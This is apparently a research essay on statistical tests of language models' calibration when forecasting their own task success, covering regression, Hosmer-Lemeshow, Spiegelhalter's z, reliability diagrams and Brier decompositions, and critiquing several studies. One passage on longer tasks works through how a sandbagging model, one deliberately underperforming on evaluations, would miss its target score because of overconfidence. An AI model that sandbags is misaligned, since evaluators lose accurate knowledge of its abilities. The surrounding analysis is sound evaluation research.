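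Like the linear regression, the logistic fit gives a correction. Replacing each forecast's log-odds with a + b logit(F) turns 0.6 into 0.4 and 0.9 into 0.5. The corrections agree at these forecasts because both fits pass exactly through the two success rates, but they differ elsewhere. For a forecast of 0.99, the linear correction gives 0.53 and the logistic one gives 0.63.

### Calibration-in-the-large

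The estimate a = −0.50 is the log-odds of success at a forecast of 0.5, where the forecast's own log-odds are 0. It implies a 38% success rate at that forecast, which the model never made. The estimate does not measure how overconfident the model is.

To measure the overall level of the forecasts, statisticians fix b at 1 and estimate only the intercept. They call the result calibration-in-the-large. In software, they enter logit(F) as an offset, a variable whose coefficient the program fixes at 1.

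For the 200 tasks, calibration-in-the-large is −1.54, about three times as far from 0 as *a* is. This means the odds of success are about a fifth of the forecast odds. Correcting only for this would change forecasts of 0.6 to 0.24 and forecasts of 0.9 to 0.66. The corrected forecasts average 0.45, the overall success rate, but neither matches the success rate of the tasks that received the original forecast.

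Calibration-in-the-large is the logistic counterpart of the mean gap, and it is 0 exactly when the mean gap is 0. It also splits the likelihood-ratio statistic of 118.4 into two parts. Letting the intercept differ from 0 while b stays at 1 accounts for 95.9, and then letting b differ from 1 accounts for the remaining 22.5. Most of the evidence that this model is miscalibrated again comes from its overall overconfidence.

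Chang, Chou and Tsai (2026), in *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City*, applied a European score for predicting survival after cardiac arrest to 209 patients in a Taiwanese city. The predictions had a good slope but the wrong level. The slope was 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.18), which is compatible with 1. But calibration-in-the-large was +0.71, so the odds of a sustained return of circulation were about twice the predicted odds. With b at 1, a patient whose score implied a 20% chance had about a 34% chance.

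### Why the slope alone is not enough

Medical papers usually call b the "calibration slope". Stevens and Poppe argue that this name is misleading because the slope alone does not measure calibration.

Stevens and Poppe's simplest demonstration uses an equation that predicts the difference between a patient's blood pressure in the clinic and at home. In one validation data set, the slope was 1.015. They then added 30 mm Hg to every prediction. The altered equation overestimated the difference for every patient, by 4 to 60 mm Hg, but its slope was still 1.015.

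The same thing can happen with self-forecasts. If a model solves 24% of the tasks it forecasts at 0.6 and 66% of those it forecasts at 0.9, b is almost exactly 1, even though the forecasts are 36 and 24 percentage points too high.

Stevens and Poppe also looked at 12 validations of prediction rules for deep vein thrombosis. The slope's correlation was 0.95 with the c-statistic (another name for AUROC) but only 0.016 with the ratio of expected to observed cases. At least in those data, the slope mostly measured discrimination.

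This matters because many researchers report only the calibration slope. Of 33 validation papers from 2016 and 2017 that used the term, 17 gave no other measure of calibration.

The reply to this objection is that nobody should read the slope on its own. The standard textbooks say to report it with the intercept or another measure of the overall level, and Stevens and Poppe agree. They object that the name "calibration slope" encourages people to ignore this advice. I find it hard to see their argument as a case against Cox's test, which already includes the intercept, but it is a good reason not to accept "the calibration slope was 0.97" as evidence that a model is calibrated.

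Forecasts can be miscalibrated even when a = 0 and b = 1. In the earlier example with forecasts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the logistic fit misses the curve, as the straight line did, and gives a = 0 and b = 1 exactly.

A good intercept and slope are also not evidence of calibration if someone used the same tasks to correct the forecasts. Stevens and Poppe point out that logistic regression guarantees good overall calibration on the data used to fit it. Refitting Cox's model to its own corrected forecasts on the same tasks always gives a = 0 and b = 1, so corrected forecasts need to be tested on new tasks.

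### Forecasts of 0 and 100%

Cox's regression is hard to apply to language models' forecasts because they are often exactly 0 or 100%, and the log-odds of those probabilities are infinite. Taken literally, a forecast of 100% means that failure is impossible, so a single failure refutes it and makes the likelihood-ratio statistic infinite too.

The usual solution is clipping, which replaces 100% with a value such as 99% and 0% with 1%. But the results can depend heavily on the value chosen. Suppose, for example, that a model states 60% for 100 tasks and solves 60 of them, and states 100% for another 100 and solves 95.

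| Value used in place of 100% | a | b | Likelihood-ratio statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 8.3 |
| 0.995 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 14.2 |
| 0.999 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 29.6 |

The data are the same in every row, but the slope falls by half and the test result changes from a clear pass to a strong rejection. Clipping the forecasts at 0.95 would make the model look perfectly calibrated.

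One defensible choice is to treat 100% as a rounded number. If a model's forecasts are all whole percentages, 100% covers everything from 99.5% upwards, which suggests clipping at 0.995. If they are all multiples of 5%, the clipping value would be 0.975. Whatever the choice, researchers should make it before they see the outcomes and report how many forecasts it affected.

The linear test doesn't need clipping. On these data it gives an intercept of 0.075, a slope of 0.875 and a W of 5.3, which is slightly too small to reject calibration. It counts a forecast of 100% with a success rate of 95% as the same five-point error as a forecast of 80% with a success rate of 75%. Whether this is a strength depends on how the forecasts are used. The difference between 95% and 99.9% matters a great deal to someone who plans to skip all checks on tasks with a forecast of 100%.

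### Choosing between the linear and logistic tests

Both tests have the same null hypothesis, because an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 give P(Y = 1) = F in either model. They differ in which kinds of miscalibration they detect most easily.

The two tests' results differ partly because the linear Wald test measures distance from the diagonal using the scatter of the observed outcomes, while the likelihood-ratio test uses the probability of those outcomes under the stated forecasts. The likelihood-ratio statistic tends to be larger than W when the forecasts are more extreme than the success rates, as in the 200-task example (118 against 81), and smaller when the success rates are more extreme.

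This can make the Wald test badly wrong for very confident models. Suppose a model forecasts a 0.5 chance of success on each of 100 tasks and solves 50, then forecasts 0.99 on each of another 100 and solves them all. A calibrated model would solve all of the second 100 about 37% of the time. But because those outcomes don't vary, the estimated standard error at 0.99 is 0 and W is infinite. The likelihood-ratio statistic is a reasonable 2.0, even though the estimate of b is also infinite.

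The rest of the difference comes from the scale. For a model to pass either test exactly, its errors Y − F must average zero. They must also be uncorrelated with F in the linear test, and with the log-odds of F in the logistic test. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the log-odds by 0.4, but moving from 0.89 to 0.99 changes them by 2.5, so the logistic test gives much more weight to errors on forecasts near 0 or 1.

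Suppose a model gives success probabilities of 0.39, 0.69 and 0.99 on 200 tasks each, and solves 66, 162 and 186 of them. The linear fit has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, so W is 0. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 9.8, with a p-value of 0.008, mainly because the model failed 14 of the tasks it gave a probability of 0.99, while a calibrated model would fail about two.

Hoga and Lehmann (2026) used the linear form in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, a study of 202 human forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus. They suspected that forecasters overstate the chance of events that could happen early, because a correct forecast then earns its reward sooner. They fitted lines for each forecaster and averaged the coefficients. For questions with a scheduled answer date, the average intercept was −0.051 and the average slope 1.07. They rejected the joint hypothesis of an intercept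 of 0 and a slope of 1 (p < 0.001), although they describe calibration on these questions as very good overall.

They justify the linear form by noting that perfect calibration is a straight line, even though calibration curves in general need not be. The logistic form includes the same diagonal, at a = 0 and b = 1, so this doesn't favour the linear form. The two forms differ only for miscalibrated forecasts, where the straight line can give impossible values. For events that could happen early, Hoga and Lehmann's line implies that those with a true frequency of 90% received an average forecast of 100.4%.

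Better reasons to use the linear form for self-forecasts are that it accepts forecasts of 0% and 100% without adjustment, its coefficients are in percentage points, and it connects directly to the mean gap. The first advantage hardly mattered to Hoga and Lehmann, who used forecasts between 1% and 99%. A reasonable approach is to describe the miscalibration with the linear estimates and, when errors among very confident forecasts would have serious consequences, to add the likelihood-ratio test with a clipping value fixed in advance.

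### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test

David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow introduced a test in 1980 that doesn't assume any curve. It sorts the tasks by forecast, divides them into groups, usually ten, and compares the observed successes in each group with the number expected from the forecasts:

H = Σ (observed − expected)² / [n π (1 − π)]

Here n is the number of tasks in a group and π is their average forecast. For self-forecasts, H approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are groups. Software often subtracts 2 from the number of groups, which is right for a model fitted to the same outcomes but not for forecasts stated by a language model.

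With one group for each forecast, the 200-task example gives H = 20²/24 + 40²/9 = 194.4. The test also rejects calibration in the curved example with forecasts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, where H is 28.5 and the critical value is 7.81. Both regression test statistics are 0 in that example.

The test's weakness is that its result depends on how the forecasts are grouped. In the earlier example where a single wide bin hid the miscalibration, with 100 tasks at each forecast, H is 137.5 for two groups and 0 for one. Less extreme choices matter too. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted how often it rained against the forecast probability for 92 daily forecasts in Niger, and the plot changed drastically between 9, 10 and 11 bins. They note that the same instability affects the Hosmer-Lemeshow test.

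Using groups of equal size doesn't remove the instability, which then typically comes from identical forecasts that fall on the boundary between two groups. This is likely to be a particular problem for language models, whose forecasts tend to repeat round numbers. If a model's forecast is 0.9 for 60 of 200 tasks, dividing the tasks into ten groups of 20 means splitting those 60 arbitrarily.

Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, list two further criticisms. The test can reject calibration but cannot show that forecasts are calibrated well enough, and with large samples it rejects essentially every model, including acceptable ones. Both criticisms apply equally to the regression tests. For example, Hoga and Lehmann rejected calibration for very good forecasts.

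### Spiegelhalter's z

In 1986 David Spiegelhalter proposed a test that needs neither groups nor a fitted curve. It compares the Brier score with the score that a calibrated forecaster would expect. If the forecasts are calibrated, the expected value of (F − Y)² for a task is F(1 − F). Subtracting this from the actual score and dividing by the standard error gives

z = Σ (Y − F)(1 − 2F) / √[Σ (1 − 2F)² F(1 − F)]

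For a calibrated model, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution. In the 200-task example, the Brier score is 0.345, but its expected value would be 0.165 if the forecasts were calibrated. The numerator is 36 and the denominator is 2.59, so z is 13.9.

The factor (1 − 2F) is positive for forecasts below 0.5, negative above 0.5 and zero at 0.5, so a large positive z means that forecasts are too extreme, and a large negative z means that they are too close to 0.5. The 200-task model has a large z because its forecasts are too high and all above 0.5, where a forecast that is too high is also too extreme.

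If a model's forecasts are too high on both sides of 0.5, the errors can cancel. Suppose a model makes equally many forecasts at 0.2 and 0.8, and solves 5% of the tasks in the first group and 65% in the second. Its forecasts are 15 points too high in both groups, but its z is exactly 0.

The table compares the tests on invented data. Each forecast value has 100 tasks and forms its own Hosmer-Lemeshow group. The critical values are 5.99 for the chi-squared tests (7.81 for Hosmer-Lemeshow in the last row) and 1.96 for z.

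| Forecasts and success rates | Linear W | Cox likelihood ratio | Spiegelhalter z | Hosmer-Lemeshow H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6: 40%, 0.9: 50% | 80.7 | 118.4 | 13.9 | 194.4 |
| 0.2: 5%, 0.8: 65% | 57.3 | 31.0 | 0 | 28.1 |
| 0.2: 50%, 0.8: 50% | 72.0 | 89.3 | 10.6 | 112.5 |
| 0.2: 30%, 0.5: 30%, 0.8: 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28.5 |

Hosmer-Lemeshow does well here only because the forecasts take two or three values, so the right groups are obvious.

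### Monotone reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots the success rate against the forecast, and a calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. Dimitriadis and colleagues (2021) removed the arbitrary choice of bins by plotting an isotonic regression, a fitted curve that never decreases.

The fitting procedure, called the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, starts with the success rate at each forecast value. Whenever a higher forecast has a lower success rate than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two and uses their combined rate, repeating this until the curve no longer falls. Suppose a model makes forecasts of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on 50 tasks each, with success rates of 40%, 60%, 50% and 80%. The rates at 0.7 and 0.8 are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges them into a flat segment at 55%. Because the data determine the bins, two researchers with the same data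 get the same diagram.

In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the resulting curves were closer to the truth than binned ones in nearly every setting. The exception was a nearly flat true curve, for which using very few bins did slightly better. This may matter for self-forecasts, which are sometimes almost unrelated to success.

A consistency band helps show whether a departure from the diagonal could be due to chance. A computer keeps the forecasts, draws new outcomes as if every forecast were correct, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the band covers the middle 90% of the curves at each forecast. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, a 2023 paper on the same diagrams, uses consistency bands by default because it treats whether departures are due to chance as the natural question to settle.

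However, *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) makes clear that these bands are pointwise. At any given forecast, a calibrated model's curve has a 90% chance of falling inside the band, but the chance that the whole curve stays inside is lower. A curve that leaves the band at one point is therefore weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks.

The confidence bands that Dimitriadis and colleagues developed in 2022 cover the whole true curve at once with at least the chosen probability, such as 95%. They assume only that the success rate never falls as the forecast rises. The method calculates exact binomial limits for every run of neighbouring forecast values and widens them to account for the number of runs. For the 200 tasks, the band runs from about 0.29 to 0.52 at a forecast of 0.6 and from about 0.38 to 0.62 at 0.9, so both forecasts lie above it.

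These bands can also provide evidence that a model is close to calibrated. If the whole band lies within ten points of the diagonal, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that the model is calibrated to within ten points at every forecast. A large p-value from any of the other tests doesn't justify that claim.

Dimitriadis and colleagues say that reasonably narrow bands need at least 5,000 observations, far more than most tests of self-forecasts have. A test of a language model may need somewhat fewer, because the width of the bands depends partly on the number of distinct forecasts. With 5,000 distinct forecasts, the method divides the permitted 5% error by about 25 million, but with the 21 multiples of 5% from 0% to 100%, it divides by only 462. Even with only 21 distinct forecasts, 100 tasks at one forecast with a success rate near a half would give limits almost 20 percentage points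 either side of that rate, before data from neighbouring forecasts narrow them.

Isotonic regression can also hide a reversed relationship. For the model that solved 90% of tasks at a forecast of 0.6 and 60% at 0.9, the algorithm merges everything into a flat line at 75%. The diagram correctly shows that the model is miscalibrated, but it makes the forecasts look unrelated to success, when higher forecasts in fact went with lower success. The raw success rates or a negative regression slope would show the reversal.

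## Calibrated but uninformative forecasts: reading the test together with discrimination

Every test so far checks whether forecasts match success rates. Forecasts that pass can still be useless for choosing tasks, like those of the earlier model that solves 45% of its tasks and forecasts 0.45 for each one. The regression can't estimate a slope for that model because its forecasts don't vary.

### Why the slope needs forecasts that vary

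The least-squares slope is

beta = Cov(Y, F) / Var(F)

The variance, Var(F), is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. The covariance, Cov(Y, F), measures how much outcomes and forecasts rise and fall together. If a model forecasts the same number for every task, both are 0, so beta is 0/0 and any line through the point (0.45, 0.45) fits the data equally well. We can then test only whether the success rate equals that forecast, which is the Holden-Peel test of the mean gap.

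If the forecasts vary slightly, the slope exists but is very imprecise. Its standard error is roughly

SD(error) / (√n × SD(F))

where SD(error) is the standard deviation of the outcomes around the line, or about 0.5 when the model solves around half of its tasks. For 200 tasks, this gives:

| SD of the forecasts | Standard error of the slope | Range of 95% of estimates if the true slope is 1 |
|---|---|---|
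| 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | −0.4 to 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 3.5 | −5.9 to 7.9 |

This makes the joint test easy to pass. Suppose a model forecasts 0.4 for 100 tasks and 0.5 for another 100, and solves 45 in each group. Its forecasts contain no information about which tasks it will solve, and the fitted slope is 0. The test still doesn't reject calibration (W = 2.0, p = 0.36), because the fitted slope is only 1.4 standard errors below 1.

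It helps to test beta = 0 separately. If we can reject neither calibration nor a slope of 0, as in this example, the data can't distinguish a calibrated, informative forecaster from one whose forecasts are unrelated to success. In the standard 200-task example, where the model forecasts 0.6 or 0.9, the slope of 0.33 is also only 1.4 standard errors from 0. That model clearly fails the joint test, and there is no good evidence that its forecasts are related to success.

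Real forecasts can have very little spread, like the Gemini 3 Pro forecasts that averaged 99% in the study by Kaddour and colleagues.

### Splitting the Brier score

A score decomposition measures calibration and discrimination in the same units. It compares three forecasts for each task: the stated forecast F, the corrected forecast C = alpha + beta F from the fitted line, and a constant forecast r equal to the overall success rate. If S is the Brier score of each set of forecasts, then

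S(F) = [S(F) − S(C)] − [S(r) − S(C)] + S(r)

This is always true, because S(C) and S(r) cancel on the right. Each part has a useful meaning:

- Miscalibration, S(F) − S(C), is how much the score improves when we correct the forecasts with the line.
- Discrimination, S(r) − S(C), is how much better the corrected forecasts are than the constant.
- Uncertainty, S(r), is the constant's own score. It equals r(1 − r) and depends only on the outcomes.

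Discrimination has a minus sign because it lowers the score.

In the 200-task example, S(F) is 0.345. The corrected forecasts are 0.4 and 0.5, so S(C) is the average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.245. The constant forecast is 0.45, so S(r) is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The decomposition is therefore

0.345 = 0.100 − 0.0025 + 0.2475

Correcting the forecasts would improve the score by 0.100, but the corrected forecasts would score only 0.0025 better than the constant forecast. Almost all of that improvement comes from learning the model's overall success rate.

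For the Brier score, the first two components also have simple formulas:

miscalibration = (mean gap)² + (1 − beta)² Var(F)

discrimination = beta² Var(F)

Here Var(F) is 0.15² = 0.0225. Miscalibration is 0.30² + (2/3)² × 0.0225 = 0.09 + 0.01, so nine tenths of it comes from the mean gap. Discrimination is (1/3)² × 0.0225 = 0.0025.

When the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, miscalibration is 0 and discrimination equals the variance of the forecasts, Var(F). A calibrated model's forecasts are therefore more informative when they vary more, which is a good reason to report their standard deviation next to any joint test that the model passes.

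The next table compares four invented forecasters that each solve 90 of 200 tasks. The last column covers the case where an operator keeps the 100 tasks with the highest forecasts and sends the rest to a stronger model.

| Forecasts (success rates) | Joint test | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Success rate on kept tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.9 (40%, 50%) | Fails, W = 81 | 0.100 | 0.0025 | 0.345 | 50% |
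| 0.45 for all (45%) | No slope; mean gap 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 45% |
| 0.4 and 0.5 (40%, 50%) | Passes, W = 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.245 | 50% |
| 0.3 and 0.9 (10%, 80%) | Fails, W = 51 | 0.025 | 0.1225 | 0.150 | 80% |

The joint test rejects the last model, even though its forecasts are by far the most useful. They are too high by 20 and 10 points, which anyone with past results can correct, whereas no adjustment to the constant forecasts would show which tasks the model will fail.

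The decomposition also helps explain W. If outcomes scatter equally around the line at every forecast, W equals n × miscalibration / S(C). For the 200 tasks this gives 200 × 0.100 / 0.245 = 81.6, close to the 80.7 from the robust formula. W contains almost no information about discrimination, which doesn't appear in the numerator. Because W is proportional to the number of tasks, the test rejects nearly every model when the sample is large.

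The log score, which is minus the average log-likelihood, has a similar decomposition if the corrected forecasts come from Cox's logistic regression. For the 200 tasks, the decomposition is 0.979 = 0.296 − 0.005 + 0.688, where the first term is miscalibration. Multiplying that term by 2n, or 400, gives the earlier likelihood-ratio statistic of 118.4.

Because the correction is a straight line, the components can miss a curved relationship between forecasts and success rates. In the earlier example with forecasts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and success rates of 30%, 30% and 90%, linear miscalibration is 0 and discrimination is 0.06. Using the actual success rate at each forecast as the correction gives miscalibration of 0.02 and discrimination of 0.08. The Brier score is 0.19 either way.

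### Testing the components

Researchers have long decomposed scores but have lacked good ways to judge how large a component is relative to chance. Dimitriadis and Puke supply tests for this. They also prove that the estimated miscalibration and discrimination are never negative, provided that the regression line minimises the score being decomposed.

Because of this guarantee, the distribution of a component's estimate depends on whether the true value is 0. If the true value is above 0, the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, but if it is 0, the estimate can only err upwards and follows a distribution related to the chi-squared. Even forecasts that are pure noise will therefore show some discrimination. With 200 tasks and a 45% success rate, their estimated discrimination is about 0.0012 on average, so the example's 0.0025 is unremarkable.

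Testing whether two forecasters are equally miscalibrated requires knowing which distribution applies, and this is usually unknown. Dimitriadis and Puke therefore reject equality only if the difference is significant under the normal approximation and at least one forecaster's miscalibration is significantly above 0. This makes the test conservative. They test for equal discrimination in the same way.

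Testing calibration and discrimination separately can reveal differences that the overall score doesn't show. In surveys, professional forecasters of US inflation usually score better than consumers, but the difference is typically not significant. Dimitriadis and Puke found that the two groups were similarly calibrated but that the professionals discriminated significantly better.

Their tests compare forecasts of the same outcomes, but two language models that forecast their own success have different outcomes, so each model has its own uncertainty term. A model that solves 95% of its tasks has an uncertainty of about 0.05 and can get a Brier score that low by always forecasting 95%, while a model that solves 50% has an uncertainty of 0.25. Comparing the two Brier scores would mostly compare the models' success rates.

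### A better forecast that fails the joint test

Dimitriadis and Puke also give a real example in which the joint test and the score give conflicting results. They evaluated forecasts of the next day's variance in the returns of a US stock index future, from 2008 to the start of 2022. The forecasts came from HAR, a model that uses price movements within each day, and GARCH, a standard baseline. They used a score designed for variances, and lower is again better.

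| Forecast | p-value of the joint test | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.001 | 1.775 | 0.034 | 6.732 | 8.473 |
| GARCH | 0.991 | 2.522 | 0.000 | 5.951 | 8.473 |

HAR scores significantly better than GARCH, even though the joint test rejects calibration for HAR and GARCH passes almost perfectly. Miscalibration worsens HAR's score by 0.034, but its better discrimination improves it by 0.781, over twenty times as much. With about 3,500 trading days of data, the test can detect miscalibration far too small to matter for choosing between the two.

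The same thing happened with forecasts of each day's 1% quantile, a loss that the market should exceed on only one day in a hundred. The only method to pass the calibration test used the quantile of the previous 250 trading days, which changes slowly and reacts late to a crisis. It had the worst score of the three methods and less than a third of HAR's discrimination. Banking regulators rely heavily on such tests, so Dimitriadis and Puke warn that the rules may favour the less informative forecasts.

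A company that chose language models by whether they pass a joint test would create the same problem, because a model could pass by learning its average success rate and giving that rate as its forecast for every task.

### Forecasts before short programming tasks

Barkan and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of both mean gaps and discrimination in language models' self-forecasts. The newest models they tested were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results describe models about a year old.

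In the first experiment, on 1,140 short Python tasks, the prompt warned that a wrong prediction of success could lead to "a very costly mistake". Every model still forecast a higher success rate than it achieved. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models but showed no trend among Llama or GPT models.

Most models had an AUROC above 0.5, so their forecasts carried some information. AUROC again improved with general capability only among the Claude models. But most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, so a smaller mean gap did not correspond to better discrimination across families.

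### What feedback on earlier failures changed

The second experiment tested whether models learn from their results. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. For each one, the model forecast its chance of success and decided whether to accept. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The earlier contracts, decisions and results stayed in the conversation, and the prompt told the model to learn from its failures.

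The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with slight adjustments for the two newest models. They used all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, so the chance of success was 50% at every position. A calibrated model's forecasts would have averaged 50%.

All the models' forecasts still averaged more than 0.5 at the ninth contract. GPT 4.1 barely changed its average forecast and still earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also became much more profitable.

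AUROC improved only slightly for most models, and for several smaller ones it got worse. Barkan and colleagues therefore attribute the higher profits mainly to accepting fewer contracts. That is right, but accepting fewer contracts can't produce a profit on its own. With half of the contracts solvable,

expected profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

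A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, and so does one that accepts half at random. Suppose a model tends to forecast 0.9 for solvable tasks and 0.8 for unsolvable ones. With an acceptance threshold of 0.5, it takes every contract and earns nothing on average, but raising the threshold to 0.85 lets it profit from the same forecasts. Feedback seems to have helped the Sonnet models use discrimination they already had.

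The models' decisions followed their forecasts. For each model, a forecast cut-off that depended on its profits so far predicted nearly all of its decisions to accept or decline. The models were also risk-averse, requiring better than even odds before accepting, so a small drop in forecasts could cause a large drop in acceptances.

These AUROCs are probably higher than they would be on ordinary tasks, because the selection removed every task that some models solved and others failed. Telling very easy tasks from very hard ones is easier than ranking the tasks in between.

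### Forecasts during longer tasks

In the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten OpenAI and Claude models attempt the 499 software repairs described earlier and make a new forecast after every tool call. They told each model in the prompt that it was being evaluated on the accuracy of its forecasts rather than on its success at the task, but they also asked it to try its best.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although forecasts should improve as a model learns more about the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at these tasks, became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

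For the Sonnet models, discrimination, measured by AUROC, rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Their forecasts first rose quickly on the tasks they would eventually solve, which separated those tasks from the rest. Later, their forecasts also rose on the tasks they would fail, which reduced the separation. In the early steps, the forecasts became more informative while the mean gap grew, and a joint test at each step would not have detected that improvement.

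AUROC rose throughout for most OpenAI models, but only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their work than after the first tool call.

Barkan and colleagues point out that overconfidence would also interfere with sandbagging, which is deliberately scoring below one's ability on an evaluation. Suppose the model from the 200-task example sandbags with a target score of 40%. Its forecasts average 0.75, so it would attempt a random 53% of the tasks and fail the rest on purpose. Its true success rate is 45%, so it would score 24%. This error depends on the mean gap between forecasts and outcomes, so the model could avoid it by learning its average success rate, without any better discrimination.

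### Small and large models on terminal tasks

Suvarna and colleagues provide newer data on the mean gap. They tested GLM-5.2, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, another small model made by training Qwen3.5-9B further on terminal tasks. They used 100 tasks from an easier benchmark, TBLite, and 89 from a harder one, Terminal-Bench 2.1. For each task, they averaged five forecasts.

| Model | Benchmark | Success rate | Average forecast (approximate) | Mean gap in points |
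|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 72.8% | 86% | −13 |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55.1% | 77% | −22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42.0% | 80% | −38 |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62.3% | 77% | −15 |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 31.5% | 56% | −24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 21.6% | 63% | −41 |

On TBLite, the models' success rates differ by 31 points, but their average forecasts differ by only 9. Most of the difference in overconfidence therefore comes from how well the models do the tasks, not from what they forecast. Qwen3.5-9B forecasts a slightly higher success rate than Tmax-9B, which solves considerably more tasks.

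Suvarna and colleagues conclude from the gaps and Brier scores that the small models are less calibrated and that their forecasts are unreliable for deciding how to allocate effort. The mean gap alone doesn't justify the claim about allocation, since an operator could subtract 38 points from every forecast to remove it. Allocation depends on discrimination, and they report neither AUROC nor a slope.

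Their Brier scores do contain some information about the slope. Combining the formulas for miscalibration and discrimination gives

Brier score = uncertainty + (mean gap)² + (1 − 2 beta) Var(F)

The last term is negative if beta is above 0.5 and positive if it is below. Varying the forecasts from task to task therefore improves the Brier score, compared with repeating the same average forecast, only if the slope is above one half. On TBLite, the published figures give:

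| Model | Brier score | Uncertainty | (Mean gap)² | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.21 | 0.198 | 0.017 | −0.005 |
| Tmax-9B | 0.30 | 0.247 | 0.048 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.40 | 0.244 | 0.144 | 0.012 |

Rounding in the published figures can move each remainder by up to about 0.01, so only the remainder for Qwen3.5-9B is clearly different from 0. That model's fitted slope on these tasks must be below 0.5. It would have had a better Brier score if it had forecast its average, 80%, for every task. That is a stronger reason than the 38-point gap to distrust its forecasts when deciding which tasks to delegate.

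The table also shows that more than half of the difference between GLM-5.2's and Tmax-9B's Brier scores comes from uncertainty. GLM-5.2 succeeds in nearly three quarters of its attempts, so its outcomes are easier to predict.

Pooling benchmarks can change the slope substantially. From TBLite to Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate falls by about 20 points and its average forecast by about 17, so a line through the two averages has a slope of around 1.2. Within TBLite, the slope is below 0.5. A pooled regression would mix these two slopes and make the model look better at forecasting individual tasks than it is.

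### Tasks that combine two domains

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models, mostly older open-weight ones, on 112 tasks. Each task combined problems from two of eight domains, such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning, and the tasks covered all 28 pairs. Each model rated its confidence in answering correctly on a scale from 0 to 100, in a separate context from the attempt.

Every model's average confidence was above 0.73 and its accuracy was below 0.54, so each was overconfident by more than 19 percentage points. The results for terminal tasks were comparable.

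Wang's headline measure is harder to interpret. The "compositional calibration error" is the average of

|forecast − accuracy| on the combined task − |forecast − accuracy| in its main domain

The compositional calibration error ranged from 0.434 to 0.758, and Wang concludes that models universally fail to predict their performance on combined tasks. But absolute errors on single tasks are large even for calibrated forecasts. If a model forecasts 0.5 for every task and solves half of them, each forecast misses its outcome by 0.5. If the accuracy in the main domain is an average over many questions, the second term could be close to 0, and this perfectly calibrated model would have a compositional calibration error of about 0.5. If that accuracy is the result of a single answer, the two terms would largely cancel. The comparison of average confidence with accuracy is better evidence.

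Another of Wang's measures, the "MIRROR gap", is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it must bet points on its answer and its accuracy when it answers normally, so it doesn't measure forecasts. Wang interprets the positive gap in all 16 models as overconfidence, but an absolute difference can't be negative, so a positive gap isn't evidence of overconfidence.

The bets are a poor substitute for probabilities. A model won its stake of 1 to 10 points if it was right and lost it if it was wrong, so to maximise its expected points it should bet 10 whenever its chance of being right is above 50% and 1 whenever it is below. Reading a bet of 10 as a forecast of 100% would make a model look badly overconfident even if it estimated its chances perfectly and bet optimally.

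Wang also tested whether self-knowledge helps models decide when to act. Telling models their scores by domain did not reduce how often they attempted a task in a weak domain and failed (0.600 without the scores and 0.605 with them). An external rule that took such tasks away from the model cut the rate to 0.143, but that reduction is largely built into the measure, which counts only failures on tasks the model attempted itself. The null result for the scores is more informative, though the preprint calls for some caution because it gives 0.937 as the highest failure rate without the scores, while its results list 1.000 for DeepSeek-V3.

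### What the published figures say about the line

None of these figures is an intercept or a slope, although some are related to them.

| Published figure | Used by | Relation to the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast minus success rate | Barkan and colleagues, Suvarna and colleagues | The mean gap with its sign reversed; gives the intercept only if the slope is 1 |
| Average confidence and accuracy | Wang | Their difference is the mean gap |
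| AUROC | Barkan and colleagues | Neither; measures discrimination by ranking |
| Brier score | Suvarna and colleagues, Wang | Neither; mixes miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty |
| Compositional calibration error | Wang | Neither |
| MIRROR gap | Wang | Neither; compares two accuracies |

An AUROC above 0.5 usually comes with a positive slope, but it doesn't determine the slope's size. Halving every forecast doubles the slope and leaves AUROC unchanged.

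Researchers could make the slope available by publishing a few more averages. For success and failure,

beta = r(1 − r) × (average F on solved tasks − average F on failed tasks) / Var(F)

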